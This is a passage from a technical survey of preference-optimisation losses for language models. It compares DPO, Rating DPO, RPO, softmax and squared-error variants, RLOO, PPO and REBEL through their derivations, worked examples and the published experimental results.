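With *R* at 9 and *V* at 1, the first quantity in the braces is about 656,000 and the second is 82. This is the exponential improvement the researchers claim, since their bound is polynomial in *R* and DPO's is exponential. They also note that their proof gives distilled DPO a bound with *R*² + *V*, so the improvement comes from using the ratings, and adding the label contributes almost nothing unless the ratings are extremely noisy.

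These are upper limits on the shortfall, and DPO's actual shortfall may be much smaller than its limit. The researchers cite an unproved conjecture that no method learning only from a fixed set of labels can avoid the exponential.

The assumptions are also demanding. Both theorems require that the labels are random draws from the Bradley–Terry model, that both answers in a pair are independent samples from a single policy, and that the model can represent the optimal policy for every bounded reward. LLM-jp-4's data would violate the first two, because the team paired the best of four answers with the worst and always labelled the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The bound for the maximum-likelihood version also requires that rating errors are independent of the labels and average out to zero, so it doesn't cover ratings with a consistent bias, such as one towards long answers.

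Rating DPO's theorem sets β₁ from the ratio between the two errors, which a developer can't calculate without knowing the true rewards. The guarantee also applies to a policy with a KL penalty smaller than β. When β₁ equals β, the penalty is β/2, which matches the double counting in the loss.

The theorem covers only policies whose margin stays within *R* of the offset. This restriction provides a stopping point, which the loss lacks. When the researchers added a penalty to enforce it, results improved for two of their three models and worsened for the third, but none of the differences was large.

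### Tests on three models

Viano and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B on UltraFeedback, in which a strong language model had rated the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval and Arena Hard. Rating DPO came first with all three models on Arena Hard. It came second or third on AlpacaEval, where the maximum-likelihood version won with Mistral and Zephyr, and NVIDIA's RPO won with Llama. No method that used only labels or only ratings came first in any of the six tests.

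The researchers chose β₁ and *V* by trying five values of each on Zephyr and comparing win rates on AlpacaEval:

| β₁ in Rating DPO | Win rate (%) | *V* in the maximum-likelihood version | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 1/10 | 23.4 | 1/10 | 17.7 |
| 1/40 | 17.8 | 1/50 | 19.1 |
| 1/100 | 16.0 | 1/100 | 23.5 |
| 1/125 | 15.2 | 1/200 | 19.6 |

They label these as win rates against the starting model. But the starting model scores 15.1 on the same scale, and a model should score about 50 against itself, so the opponent was presumably GPT-4. The standard error is about 1.5 points for the best settings.

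Both methods are sensitive to their constants. Training with β₁ or *V* set to 1 left the model worse than before. The researchers chose the constants by testing Zephyr on AlpacaEval, so Zephyr's result on that benchmark partly reflects the tuning. They reused the values for Llama and Mistral, which makes those four tests more convincing. Most of the competing methods ran at standard DPO settings, with β at 0.1.

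The comparison with distilled DPO is hard to interpret. If both methods used the same β and the same scale for the scores, distilled DPO and the maximum-likelihood version have nearly the same target for every pair at the chosen *V*, yet the maximum-likelihood version did better. The researchers had lowered the learning rate for distilled DPO to a tenth of the usual value to get good results from it, and the difference in learning rate could matter more than the hard label.

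There is also a problem with the comparison with RPO. NVIDIA's formula is the KL divergence from the judge's probability *p* to the model's probability σ(*m*). Viano and colleagues write it the other way round, with the model's probability first. Both versions have their minimum at the same margin, but the forces differ:

$$p-\sigma(m)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\eta\,(s_1-s_2)-m\big)$$

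The left-hand expression is the force in NVIDIA's version, and the right-hand one is the force in the reversed version. Suppose η is 1 and the policy has pair B badly wrong, with a margin of −9. The force correcting it is almost 1 in NVIDIA's version but 0.002 in the reversed version. If the training code followed the printed formula, the experiments did not test the loss that NVIDIA used. Viano and colleagues found RPO difficult to tune and attributed this to its loss not being smooth. Both versions are smooth functions of the margin, but the reversed one is nearly flat far from the target, which could make it hard to train.

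On much smaller models from the SmolLM2 family, Rating DPO won more than 90 per cent of the time. It was third at 135 million parameters, roughly level with RPO at 360 million, and clearly first at 1.7 billion. The best β₁ for the largest of these models was 0.005, a twentieth of the value for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. The ratings were the same, so how much to trust them depends on more than their accuracy. Viano and colleagues say that their theory doesn't explain this.

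### Wrong and missing ratings

To test Rating DPO with bad ratings, the researchers swapped the two scores in 10 or 30 per cent of the pairs and trained Llama again. Performance hardly changed with β₁ at 1/10, but fell quickly with β₁ at 1/40, which puts four times as much weight on the ratings. The results were similar when they added random noise to the ratings instead. Performance held up at both settings with a little noise, but only at 1/10 with a lot.

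The swaps are a milder test than they appear, because they changed the scores but not the labels. A swapped pair has a negative offset. At β₁ = 1/10, a swap reduces the starting force of a pair with a gap of 2 from 0.88 to 0.12, so the policy still learns the right preference from it, but more slowly. At β₁ = 1/40, the force after a swap is about 0.0003, so the pair has almost no effect on training.

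This would be a realistic test for a dataset in which people chose the winners and a model supplied the ratings. When one judge provides both, scores in the wrong order also reverse the label. The offset is then positive and strengthens the push toward the wrong response, more so when the judge's error is larger.

Some datasets have ratings for only part of the pairs. The maximum-likelihood version can handle this because its loss is a sum, and a pair without ratings contributes only the DPO term. With half of the ratings missing, this version still did better than DPO on Mistral. Rating DPO needs a gap for every pair, so a developer would first have to train a reward model on the available ratings and use it to fill in the others.

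### Choosing and ordering pairs by the gap

The score gap can also determine which pairs the policy is trained on, and when, without appearing in the loss. The simplest method is to discard pairs with close scores, as LLM-jp-4's filter does. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* that those pairs are worth keeping for another purpose.

An experiment on UltraFeedback confirmed that DPO learns less from pairs with close scores. The dataset was divided into three groups by score gap, and a separate Llama-3-8B model was trained with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group. The wider the gap, the better the model did on AlpacaEval 2. About half of the dataset's 61,000 pairs have a gap below 1.

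Their method, MixDPO, sorts the pairs from the widest gap to the narrowest. It runs DPO on those with a gap of at least 0.5, then supervised fine-tuning on the better answers from the remaining 7,387 pairs. Training in this order beat training in random order, and the supervised stage improved the results further. Pang and colleagues report that MixDPO outperformed DPO and several of its variants, especially on length-corrected win rate. They also found that the supervised stage counteracted DPO's tendency to produce overly long answers, so some of the gain may come from shorter answers rather than from anything particular to close pairs.

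The threshold creates an abrupt change. A pair with a gap of 0.51 gets the full force of DPO, while the losing answer in a pair with a gap of 0.49 has no effect on training. A soft label makes the transition gradual. At η = 0.25, a gap of 0.5 gives a soft label of 0.53 and a starting force of only 0.03. The MixDPO experiments did not include a soft-label loss as a baseline, so it is unclear whether the separate supervised stage does better. Like the SFT term, the supervised stage trains the policy to imitate the better answer even when both are poor.

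Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, use close pairs in the opposite way, as material for a preference loss. They prompted a model to solve each of 450 maths problems with eight strategies, such as working backwards or checking each step. A language model then gave every solution a score between 0 and 1 for correctness, efficiency and coherence. Training had two phases:

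1. The best solution to each problem formed a pair with each of the other seven, giving 3,150 pairs with an average gap of 0.35. These taught the model which strategy to choose.
2. Solutions that used the same strategy formed another 2,680 pairs, usually an original and a version that the model had repaired. These taught it to carry the strategy out. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of these pairs close, with a gap below 0.15.

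They report that the accuracy of strategy selection rose from 35–46 per cent to 68–78 per cent across seven models, and that scores on maths problems like those in training rose by up to 6.6 points.

The paper's method does not support all of its theory. Mohsin and colleagues say they replace binary labels with continuous scores, and that at the minimum of the loss, the difference in implicit reward equals the difference in score. But the loss they print is plain DPO, and the higher-scored solution always wins, so the best margin is infinite. The equality would hold if the labels were drawn at random with odds set by the score gap, but the worse solution would then have to win 41 per cent of the comparisons at the average gap in the first phase.

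They also prove that learning from scores needs fewer observations than learning from comparisons, by a factor of about *K* log *K* for *K* solutions to each problem, or 24 for their eight. They assume the number of comparisons grows as *K*² log *K*. This is faster than the number of distinct pairs, which is only 28 for eight solutions, so the result can apply only where the same comparisons recur. The advantage also applies to a learner that fits the scores themselves, whereas the printed loss uses them only to decide which pairs to build and which answer wins.

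## A controlled comparison of the losses by NVIDIA

NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B and some of the Llama-Nemotron models with RPO, but didn't report how DPO would have performed instead. In 2025 Sun and colleagues, also at NVIDIA, compared the losses using the same starting models, prompts and judge for each. They first wrote the methods as versions of one formula so that they could change one part at a time.

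### One formula for several methods

Every loss in the family measures the distance between the model margin and a target:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{D}\big[\,m\;\big\|\;\eta\,(s_1-s_2)\,\big]$$

The distance can be half the squared difference. It can also be a KL divergence, if the logistic function first turns both numbers into probabilities, and this gives the soft-label loss. Methods that don't use scores replace the scaled score gap with a constant.

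| Method | Distance | Target margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | KL | Infinite |
| Conservative DPO | KL | log((1 − ε)/ε) for every pair |
| RPO, as in Nemotron-4 340B | KL | η times the score gap |
| IPO | Squared | ½ for every pair |
| Distilled DPO | Squared | η times the score gap |

DPO and RPO differ only in their targets, so comparing them tests the value of graded scores. Distilled DPO differs from DPO in both its target and its distance measure, so if it performs worse, the cause may be the squared error rather than the scores.

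SimPO fits the formula less well. This variant of DPO drops the reference policy and divides each answer's log-probability by its length. Sun and colleagues treat it as DPO with a reference policy whose log-probability is proportional to length, though they admit that no valid probability distribution has this form. Another problem is that such a reference would subtract a fixed amount for each token, whereas SimPO divides by the number of tokens.

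*Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar, 2025) unifies the variants differently, by keeping DPO's loss and changing the reference policy. This reproduces SimPO's division by response length only if the reference is defined in terms of the policy being trained, but the paper's derivation of the optimal policy holds the reference fixed.

Rating DPO fits their scheme, although they don't discuss it. Reweighting the reference policy by exp(rating/β₁) turns plain DPO into Rating DPO. The ratings then change the point from which DPO measures the margin, whereas in RPO they change the margin's target.

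### More than two answers

A judge that scores answers separately can score four as easily as two. To use them all, Sun and colleagues replace the logistic function with the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. For *K* answers, write *a_k* for β times the log-ratio of answer *k*. The target and predicted probabilities are

$$q_k=\frac{e^{\eta s_k}}{\sum_j e^{\eta s_j}},\qquad \hat q_k=\frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

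and the loss is the KL divergence from the first list to the second. The unknown term β log *Z*(*x*) would add the same amount to every *a_k*, which leaves the softmax unchanged. With two answers, this is the soft-label loss.

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, had already derived the same loss by training a model to identify which of *K* answers came from the optimal policy when the others came from the reference policy. The optimal policy reweights each answer by the exponential of its scaled score, so the probability that answer *k* came from it is *q_k*. Training the model on this task gives the softmax loss, which they call InfoNCA. When η is infinite, all the target probability goes to the best answer, and with two answers the loss becomes DPO.

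InfoNCA compares answers only with each other, so like DPO it allows all their probabilities to fall together. A second loss, NCA, fixes this by asking whether a single answer came from the optimal policy or the reference policy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NCA}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[q_k\log\sigma(a_k)+\tfrac1K\log\sigma(-a_k)\Big]$$

The first term raises an answer's probability and the second lowers it. They balance when *a_k* equals log(*K q_k*). The best answer's *q_k* is at least 1/*K*, so its target *a_k* is never negative, and its probability should end no lower than it was under the reference policy. For pair A, with η at 0.25 and β at 0.5, the better answer's target probability is 1.55 times its reference probability, and the worse answer's is 0.57 times. Their ratio is 2.7, the same as under the soft-label loss, but NCA also determines each factor separately.

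NCA therefore has much of the effect of an SFT term without an extra weight to tune. It did well on reasoning problems, as the SFT term did for Pang and colleagues. Chen and colleagues trained two Mistral models on pairs with hard labels and averaged their scores over eight tests of reasoning, coding and maths. The smaller model's average rose from 24.5 per cent to 25.5 with DPO and to 35.7 with NCA. The larger model's average started at 56.3 per cent, fell to 50.1 with DPO and rose to 57.9 with NCA.

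### The gradient and RLOO

All these losses depend on the policy only through the values *a_k*, and the gradient of *a_k* is β times the gradient of the answer's log-probability. By the chain rule, a step of gradient descent therefore moves the policy in the direction

$$\beta\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_k|x),\qquad w_k=-\frac{\partial\mathbb{D}}{\partial a_k}$$

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive weight *w_k* and lowers that of answers with a negative one. For the softmax loss, the weight is *q_k* − *q̂_k*, the target probability minus the predicted one.

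Squared error needs an adjustment before it can handle *K* answers, because the unknown β log *Z*(*x*) would not cancel. Sun and colleagues subtract from each answer's value the average value of the other answers, which removes any shared constant. Apart from a constant factor, the result is distilled DPO's loss summed over every possible pair. Its weights are

$$w_k=\frac{K}{K-1}\Big[R_k-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne k}R_j\Big],\qquad R_k=\eta s_k-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_k|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_k|x)}$$

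When η is 1, the part in square brackets also appears in REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) proposed for language models in *Back to Basics*. RLOO is based on REINFORCE, an older method that samples an answer and changes its log-probability in proportion to its reward. The reward here is *R_k*, the judge's score minus a penalty for diverging from the reference policy.

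Rewards from single answers are noisy. If a prompt is easy, every answer to it scores well, and plain REINFORCE reinforces them all. RLOO samples several answers and subtracts from each reward the average of the others, so it reinforces only the answers that score above that average. Lambert explains that the average must exclude the answer's own reward so that the subtracted amount doesn't depend on the answer, which keeps the gradient estimate unbiased.

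When the answers are fresh samples from the current policy, RLOO and the squared-error loss therefore make the same update, up to a constant factor that the learning rate can absorb. On stored answers, the formula is the same but no longer estimates the gradient of the RLHF objective. According to *Llama-Nemotron*, NVIDIA used RLOO to train Super and Ultra to follow instructions, using a program to judge the answers.

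Suppose one prompt has all four answers from pairs A and B, scored 10, 7, 5 and 1. At the first step, before the policy has changed, the weights differ as follows. The last row omits the constant 4/3.

| Judge's score | 10 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, η = 0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.19 |
| Softmax, η = 1 | +0.70 | −0.20 | −0.24 | −0.25 |
| Squared error, η = 1 | +5.67 | +1.67 | −1.00 | −6.33 |

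Squared error pushes hardest on the terrible answer, while the softmax loss pushes hardest on the best one. At η = 1, the softmax loss lowers the decent answer, scored 7, almost as strongly as the terrible one. The softmax weights stay between −1 and 1 however extreme the scores are.

On fresh samples, RLOO follows the gradient of the RLHF objective on average, while the softmax loss does not in general. Both still lead to the same optimal policy, because every weight is zero there under either loss.

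### The experiment

Sun and colleagues used Nemotron-4 340B's reward model both to score the training answers and to grade the trained models. The experiment therefore measures how well each loss raises this reward model's scores, and people may not find the higher-scoring answers better.

The NVIDIA researchers argue that ordinary benchmarks hide differences between losses, because the training data and the benchmark may reward different things. To test this, they ran DPO once on prompts from real users and once on synthetic prompts. The judge's scores rose steadily during both runs and distinguished between them, while MT-Bench scores mostly fluctuated. On new user prompts, the model trained on user prompts beat its starting model 70.5 per cent of the time, compared with 67.3 per cent for the model trained on synthetic prompts. On AlpacaEval's prompts, the model trained on synthetic prompts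 did better, with 73.3 per cent against 71.6, so even in this comparison the ranking depends on the evaluation prompts.

The main experiment went as follows:

1. They fine-tuned Llama 3 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 100,000 answers by the Nemotron-4 340B chat model.
2. Each fine-tuned model wrote several answers to each of 120,000 other user prompts.
3. The judge scored the answers. The best one became the preferred answer, and a random one from the rest became the rejected answer.
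4. They trained for one epoch with each loss, saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and kept the one with the highest average score on 1,024 validation prompts.
5. The judge compared that checkpoint's answers with the starting model's on 1,024 test prompts.

NVIDIA's researchers tuned β for the RPO losses, and for the soft-label loss they also tried values of η from 1 to 100. The 8B results are averages over three runs, but each 70B result comes from one run. The table gives win rates over the starting model on the test prompts. It includes KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad.

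| Win rate (%) | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| **Stored answers, two per prompt** | | |
| DPO | 70.5 | 81.7 |
| SimPO | 71.6 | 79.6 |
| Soft-label RPO | 69.1 | 78.7 |
| KTO | 65.8 | 68.9 |
| Squared error | 63.3 | 72.1 |
| **Stored answers, four per prompt** | | |
| Softmax RPO | 70.2 | 77.1 |
| Squared error | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| **Fresh answers, four per prompt** | | |
| Softmax RPO | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| Squared error (RLOO) | 77.9 | 78.5 |
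| **Fresh answers, learnt reward model** | | |
| Softmax RPO | 57.3 | 52.9 |
| Squared error (RLOO) | 57.3 | 52.6 |

### Stored answers: no gain over DPO

Offline, the soft-label loss did not beat DPO, even though it had the judge's exact scores and the same judge graded the results. For the 8B models, the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap, at 69.3 to 71.7 for DPO and 67.6 to 70.6 for RPO. On AlpacaEval's prompts, RPO was slightly ahead, at 72.8 per cent to 71.6. With the 70B models, DPO led by 3 points on the test prompts and by 1.3 on AlpacaEval, but single runs are not enough to establish differences of that size. In a separate experiment, one round of DPO on the 8B model reached 68.0 per cent, 2.5 points below DPO's result in the table.

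Soft-label RPO also approaches DPO as η grows. The judge's scores were close together, averaging 5.3 for the 8B starting model and 5.5 after DPO. A gap of 0.2 gives a soft label just above one half at η = 1 and almost 1 at η = 100, where the loss is nearly identical to DPO's. The tuning range thus ran from strongly graded labels to nearly hard ones, and nothing in it clearly beat DPO. Sun and colleagues don't report their final η, so the RPO run in the table may have been close to DPO.

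Squared error did clearly worse, although its target also came from the scores. Its gradient has no upper limit, so a few broken answers with very low scores can dominate a batch. Sun and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it would also account for why several RLOO runs with the 70B model crashed in their online experiments while the softmax runs stayed stable.

### Whether the design hid an advantage

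Pairing the best answer with a random one favours hard labels, because it makes close pairs rarer. If a prompt has four answers whose scores follow a bell curve, very close pairs are about 40 per cent less common than with two answers picked at random. The preferred answer is also always the best available. DPO therefore less often pushes down a good answer because it narrowly lost, which was the problem that led NVIDIA to RPO.

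Other experiments give mixed evidence. Graded losses beat plain DPO on Arnesen and colleagues' debate speeches, which nobody had selected for quality. With PaLM 2, however, the soft-label loss fell further behind DPO when the researchers removed the confident labels. Sun and colleagues could have tested the idea by training on random pairs of the answers they had already scored.

The way Sun and colleagues chose checkpoints probably mattered as well. DPO's loss has no stopping point of its own, so they supplied one by keeping the checkpoint that scored best with the same judge used in the final evaluation. A developer without such a reliable judge might stop training too late.

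The offline results also include only reward, not distance from the reference policy, so Sun and colleagues' table does not show whether soft-label RPO reached its reward while staying closer to the reference.

### Fresh answers

Sampling new answers during training helped more than any change of offline loss. With four answers per prompt, results with the softmax loss rose from 70.2 to 78.6 per cent on the 8B model and from 77.1 to 85.7 per cent on the 70B. The 70B online runs lasted at most 250 steps, each with 64 prompts, so they covered only 13 per cent of the prompts used in the offline runs.

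The choice of loss still mattered. With the 70B model, RLOO reached 78.5 per cent, less than DPO had reached with stored answers, while the softmax loss reached 85.7 per cent. During training, the softmax loss's reward rose faster than RLOO's, and its KL divergence from the reference policy rose more slowly. Sun and colleagues conclude that it is the better optimiser for the RLHF objective. With the 8B model, though, the two losses were within a point of each other on the test prompts and three points apart on AlpacaEval.

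Both online losses use the judge's scores, and DPO was not run online. The advantage of the softmax loss over RLOO is therefore evidence about how to use scores, but it doesn't show whether scores work better than hard labels. An online DPO run could have tested this by using the same judge to choose the best of four fresh answers as the preferred one.

### When the judge is only an imitation

The online runs had unlimited access to the true judge. If the true judges are people, a developer has to train a reward model on their choices and optimise against that instead. Sun and colleagues simulated this by training reward models on the preference dataset, starting from the fine-tuned Llama models. They then repeated the online runs with these reward models as judges.

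The gain almost disappeared with the softmax loss, as the 70B model beat its starting point only 52.9 per cent of the time. DPO, trained directly on the same preference pairs, had reached 81.7 per cent. During training the learnt model's scores kept rising while the true judge's scores fell, which is the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues had studied. Fresh answers made the problem worse because the policy could keep finding new answers that the learnt model overrated, which it can't do with stored answers.

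A learnt reward model may still be useful. Fisch and colleagues trained reward models on the same preferences as DPO and got better policies from them in several tests, but they used the scores offline, on a fixed set of answers. Sun and colleagues did not try that, and they describe their own reward-model training as naive.

### Repeated rounds

Sun and colleagues also trained in three rounds, updating the starting point and reference policy each time, as NVIDIA had for Nemotron-4 340B. Offline training used new answers from the latest policy in every round.

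| Win rate over the original model (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, offline, 8B | 68.0 | 76.1 | 83.0 |
| Soft-label RPO, offline, 70B | 75.9 | 85.2 | 90.3 |
| Softmax RPO, online, 70B | 85.7 | 88.3 | 90.1 |

After three rounds, offline training had caught up with online training on the test prompts, although online training still led on AlpacaEval by 93.8 to 92.2 per cent. Offline rounds are also more efficient, since a developer can generate all the answers for a round at once. DPO gained 15 points over three rounds without using the sizes of the score gaps, so grading could have contributed little to the improvement in Nemotron-4 340B over its three rounds of RPO.

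Extra rounds act partly like a smaller β. But Sun and colleagues had already tuned β for a single round, so training harder on the first set of answers was probably not enough. The later rounds also added 150,000 new prompts, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of these prompts from that of the fresh answers.

Sun and colleagues recommend repeated online training with the softmax loss for developers who have a strong reward model or a program that checks answers. They recommend repeated offline rounds with soft-label RPO for those who rely on human labels. Their results support repeating the rounds but not choosing RPO over DPO, and human labels usually lack the scores that RPO needs.

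### Other comparisons

Chen and colleagues seem at first to contradict these results. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, which has four scored answers for each prompt. DPO used the best answer and a random one, while InfoNCA used all four. InfoNCA scored 7.63 on MT-Bench and 92.4 per cent on AlpacaEval, compared with 7.34 and 90.6 per cent for DPO.

They also ran InfoNCA with only two answers per prompt, which makes it the soft-label loss, and it scored 7.38 and 90.7, almost the same as DPO. Their result on best-against-random pairs therefore matched NVIDIA's, and InfoNCA's gain over DPO appeared when it was given the extra answers. When they gave DPO all four answers, by pairing the best with each of the others, human raters preferred the result to ordinary DPO 58.1 per cent of the time, compared with 56.9 for InfoNCA. However, that version of DPO fell to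 7.22 on MT-Bench.

Increasing the number of answers per prompt from two to four improved InfoNCA's results on both benchmarks, but Sun and colleagues found no significant improvement from adding answers. The difference may come from the data. Several models wrote UltraFeedback's answers, so a third or fourth answer could add something new, whereas all of NVIDIA's came from one model.

Findings from 2025 and 2026 are divided. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) is closest in method to NVIDIA's comparison, since it tunes β separately for each loss and tries several learning rates before ranking the losses. Viano and colleagues reported better results for Rating DPO than for DPO, but left most of the competing methods at standard settings.

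Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MaPPO*, report a larger gain. They rescale the judge's scores so that the gap Δ lies between 0 and 1, and use it to shrink the rejected answer's part of the margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MaPPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(a_w-\Delta\,a_l\big)$$

With Mistral-7B-Instruct, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from DPO's 18.2 per cent to 30.6 per cent, and the score on Arena-Hard from 14.2 to 18.4. But MaPPO adds more than grading. Its gradient combines DPO's direction, with weight Δ, and the direction of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the better answer, with weight 1 − Δ. When the two answers have similar scores, MaPPO mostly imitates the better one, so some of the gain may come from the SFT term.

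In their own example of both effects, the judge scored two correct solutions to a simple sum 0.95 and 0.91. DPO lowered the log-probability of the better one from −14.3 to −121.5, while MaPPO raised it to −10.4. The log-probability of the other fell from −43.4 to −443.2 with DPO and to −321.1 with MaPPO, although its score was only 0.04 lower.

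## How these methods relate to PPO

Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO to reach the optimum of the RLHF objective without PPO. Losses that fit the model margin to a judge's score gap target the same optimum with the same scores as PPO, and differ from it mainly in their optimisation method.

### How PPO trains a language model

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. With a language model, each token counts as one action, and training repeats this cycle:

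1. The current policy writes an answer to each prompt in a batch.
2. The judge, usually a reward model, scores each finished answer.
3. PPO subtracts a penalty for straying from the reference policy.
4. A value model helps to estimate each token's advantage, which is how much better the answer turned out than expected before that token.
5. The policy takes several training steps on the batch, making tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It then writes new answers.

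After the third step, the reward for an answer is the judge's score minus β times the log-ratio, a form that *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) traces to work from 2019:

$$s(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The average of this reward over the policy's own answers is the RLHF objective. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the penalty can be divided among the tokens, but the judge's score is added only at the last token.

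The value model is a second network that reads the prompt and the answer so far and predicts the reward still to come. Write *V_t* for its prediction just before token *t* and *R_t* for the reward at that token. With no discount for later rewards, the usual estimate of the advantage is

$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots,\qquad \delta_t=R_t+V_{t+1}-V_t$$

Suppose the value model predicts a reward of 5 before a token and 6.5 after it, and the judge scores the finished answer 7. Ignoring the penalty, the token's advantage is 1.5 if λ is 0 and 2 if λ is 1. Raising λ makes the advantage depend less on the value model's predictions, which may be wrong, and more on the answer's final score, which may be due to later tokens.

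The policy then maximises the clipped objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}$$

Here π_old is the policy that generated the batch, and the clip function limits the ratio ρ to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.10. If the token's advantage is positive, raising its probability above 0.12 no longer increases the objective, and if the advantage is negative, lowering it below 0.08 no longer does. If a token with a positive advantage has become less likely, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so training can still raise its probability.

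Without the clip, taking several steps on the same answers can change the policy far more than those answers justify. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of PPO on seven robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. The version with a clip at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The version with no clip averaged −0.39, largely because of a very bad result on one task. The best version with a penalty on the KL divergence between successive policies averaged 0.74.

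*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clip as an approximate limit on the size of each update. The clip has no effect on the first step after sampling, when every ratio is 1. Each new batch has a new π_old, so the limit moves with the policy. The clip therefore affects how fast the policy changes, while the penalty for leaving the frozen reference policy determines where it should end up.

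### The same optimum

At the optimal policy of the RLHF objective, every answer earns the same reward once PPO has subtracted the penalty:

$$s(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}=\beta\log Z(x)$$

No answer is then better than expected, so every advantage is zero and PPO has nothing left to change. Subtracting this equation for one answer from the same equation for another cancels the right-hand sides and shows that the model margin equals the score gap. The soft-label and squared-error losses reach their minimum under the same condition when η is 1. For any other η, PPO has the same optimum as these losses if its judge's scores are multiplied by η.

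PPO and score-matching variants of DPO lead to the same policy only if they use the same scores, β and reference policy, training finds the exact optimum, and the network can represent it. The DPO training pairs must also link all possible answers to one another, directly or through chains of comparisons, because a score-matching loss doesn't constrain answers outside its data. PPO can miss answers too, since it learns only from those the policy generates, and an excellent answer may be too unlikely to appear.

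Hard-label DPO and the offset losses need not share this optimum. With η at 0.25, the optimum is a margin of 0.5 for pair A and 2.25 for pair B. The table shows the force each loss still applies at those margins when the higher-scored answer is always labelled as preferred.

| Loss | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Soft label | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |
| DPO | 0.378 | 0.095 |
| DPO with a linear offset | 0.500 | 0.500 |
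| GDPO | 0.115 | 0.113 |

With randomly drawn labels, DPO would share the optimum too. The linear offset still would not, because it counts the score gap twice.

### Fresh answers, credit and cost

PPO has to learn from answers written by the current policy or a very recent version of it. *BiasGRPO* (2026) says that a policy often generalises better when it explores its own answers in this way. A score-matching loss can use answers from any model, including a stronger one, but the training data won't reflect what the policy has begun to write unless the developer collects new answers.

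PPO also assigns credit more finely than DPO. Suppose two solutions to a sum are identical until one of them gets a digit wrong. The shared opening cancels in DPO's margin, but DPO pushes down every later token of the wrong solution with equal weight, including sensible phrases. PPO's value model should predict a lower reward as soon as the wrong digit appears, so most of the penalty goes to that digit. This depends on the value model's accuracy, because the judge scores only the finished solution.

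GRPO has no value model and gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so in this respect it is closer to DPO than to PPO. How finely a method assigns credit can affect its results. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), a controlled study on models of several sizes, a token-level version of GRPO did better than a related sentence-level method.

PPO uses a policy, a reference policy, a judge and a value model. It trains the policy and the value model, which takes more memory than running them, and training must pause between updates while the policy generates answers. Offline methods generate and score answers only once. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains agents to carry out research tasks, uses DPO instead of online reinforcement learning for this reason. Its developers scored several attempts at each task and paired the best two with the worst two, which gave about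 21,000 pairs after filtering. They used the scores only to build the pairs.

### REBEL, between distillation and PPO

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, asked how much of PPO a language model really needs. Their algorithm has no value model and no clip. In each iteration, the current policy π_t writes two answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{REBEL}}=\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1|x)}{\pi_t(y_1|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2|x)}{\pi_t(y_2|x)}-(s_1-s_2)\Big)^2$$

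The resulting policy becomes π_t for the next iteration. This is distilled DPO with fresh answers and the current policy as the reference. The second answer can also come from a stored dataset.

Because REBEL's reference model changes during training, the score gaps add up without limit, as they did over NVIDIA's rounds of RPO. REBEL therefore has the same optimum as PPO only if the reward also includes a penalty for diverging from the original model.

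When both answers are sampled from the current policy, REBEL's first gradient step in each iteration matches RLOO's with two samples, up to a constant factor. Gao and colleagues prove a closer link to the natural policy gradient, an older method that limits how much the policy's probabilities change rather than its parameters. Its update requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, which is impractical for a network with billions of them. They show that if the log-ratios are replaced by their linear approximations, the best fit to the score gaps is the natural policy gradient update. REBEL fits the gaps by ordinary gradient descent, so it doesn't need the matrix. PPO was a substitute for the same family of methods that needed less computation, but Gao and colleagues object that its clip doesn't guarantee that successive policies stay close.

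They also bound how far the best policy from *T* iterations falls short of any chosen comparison policy. The shortfall is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{1/T}+\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon}$$

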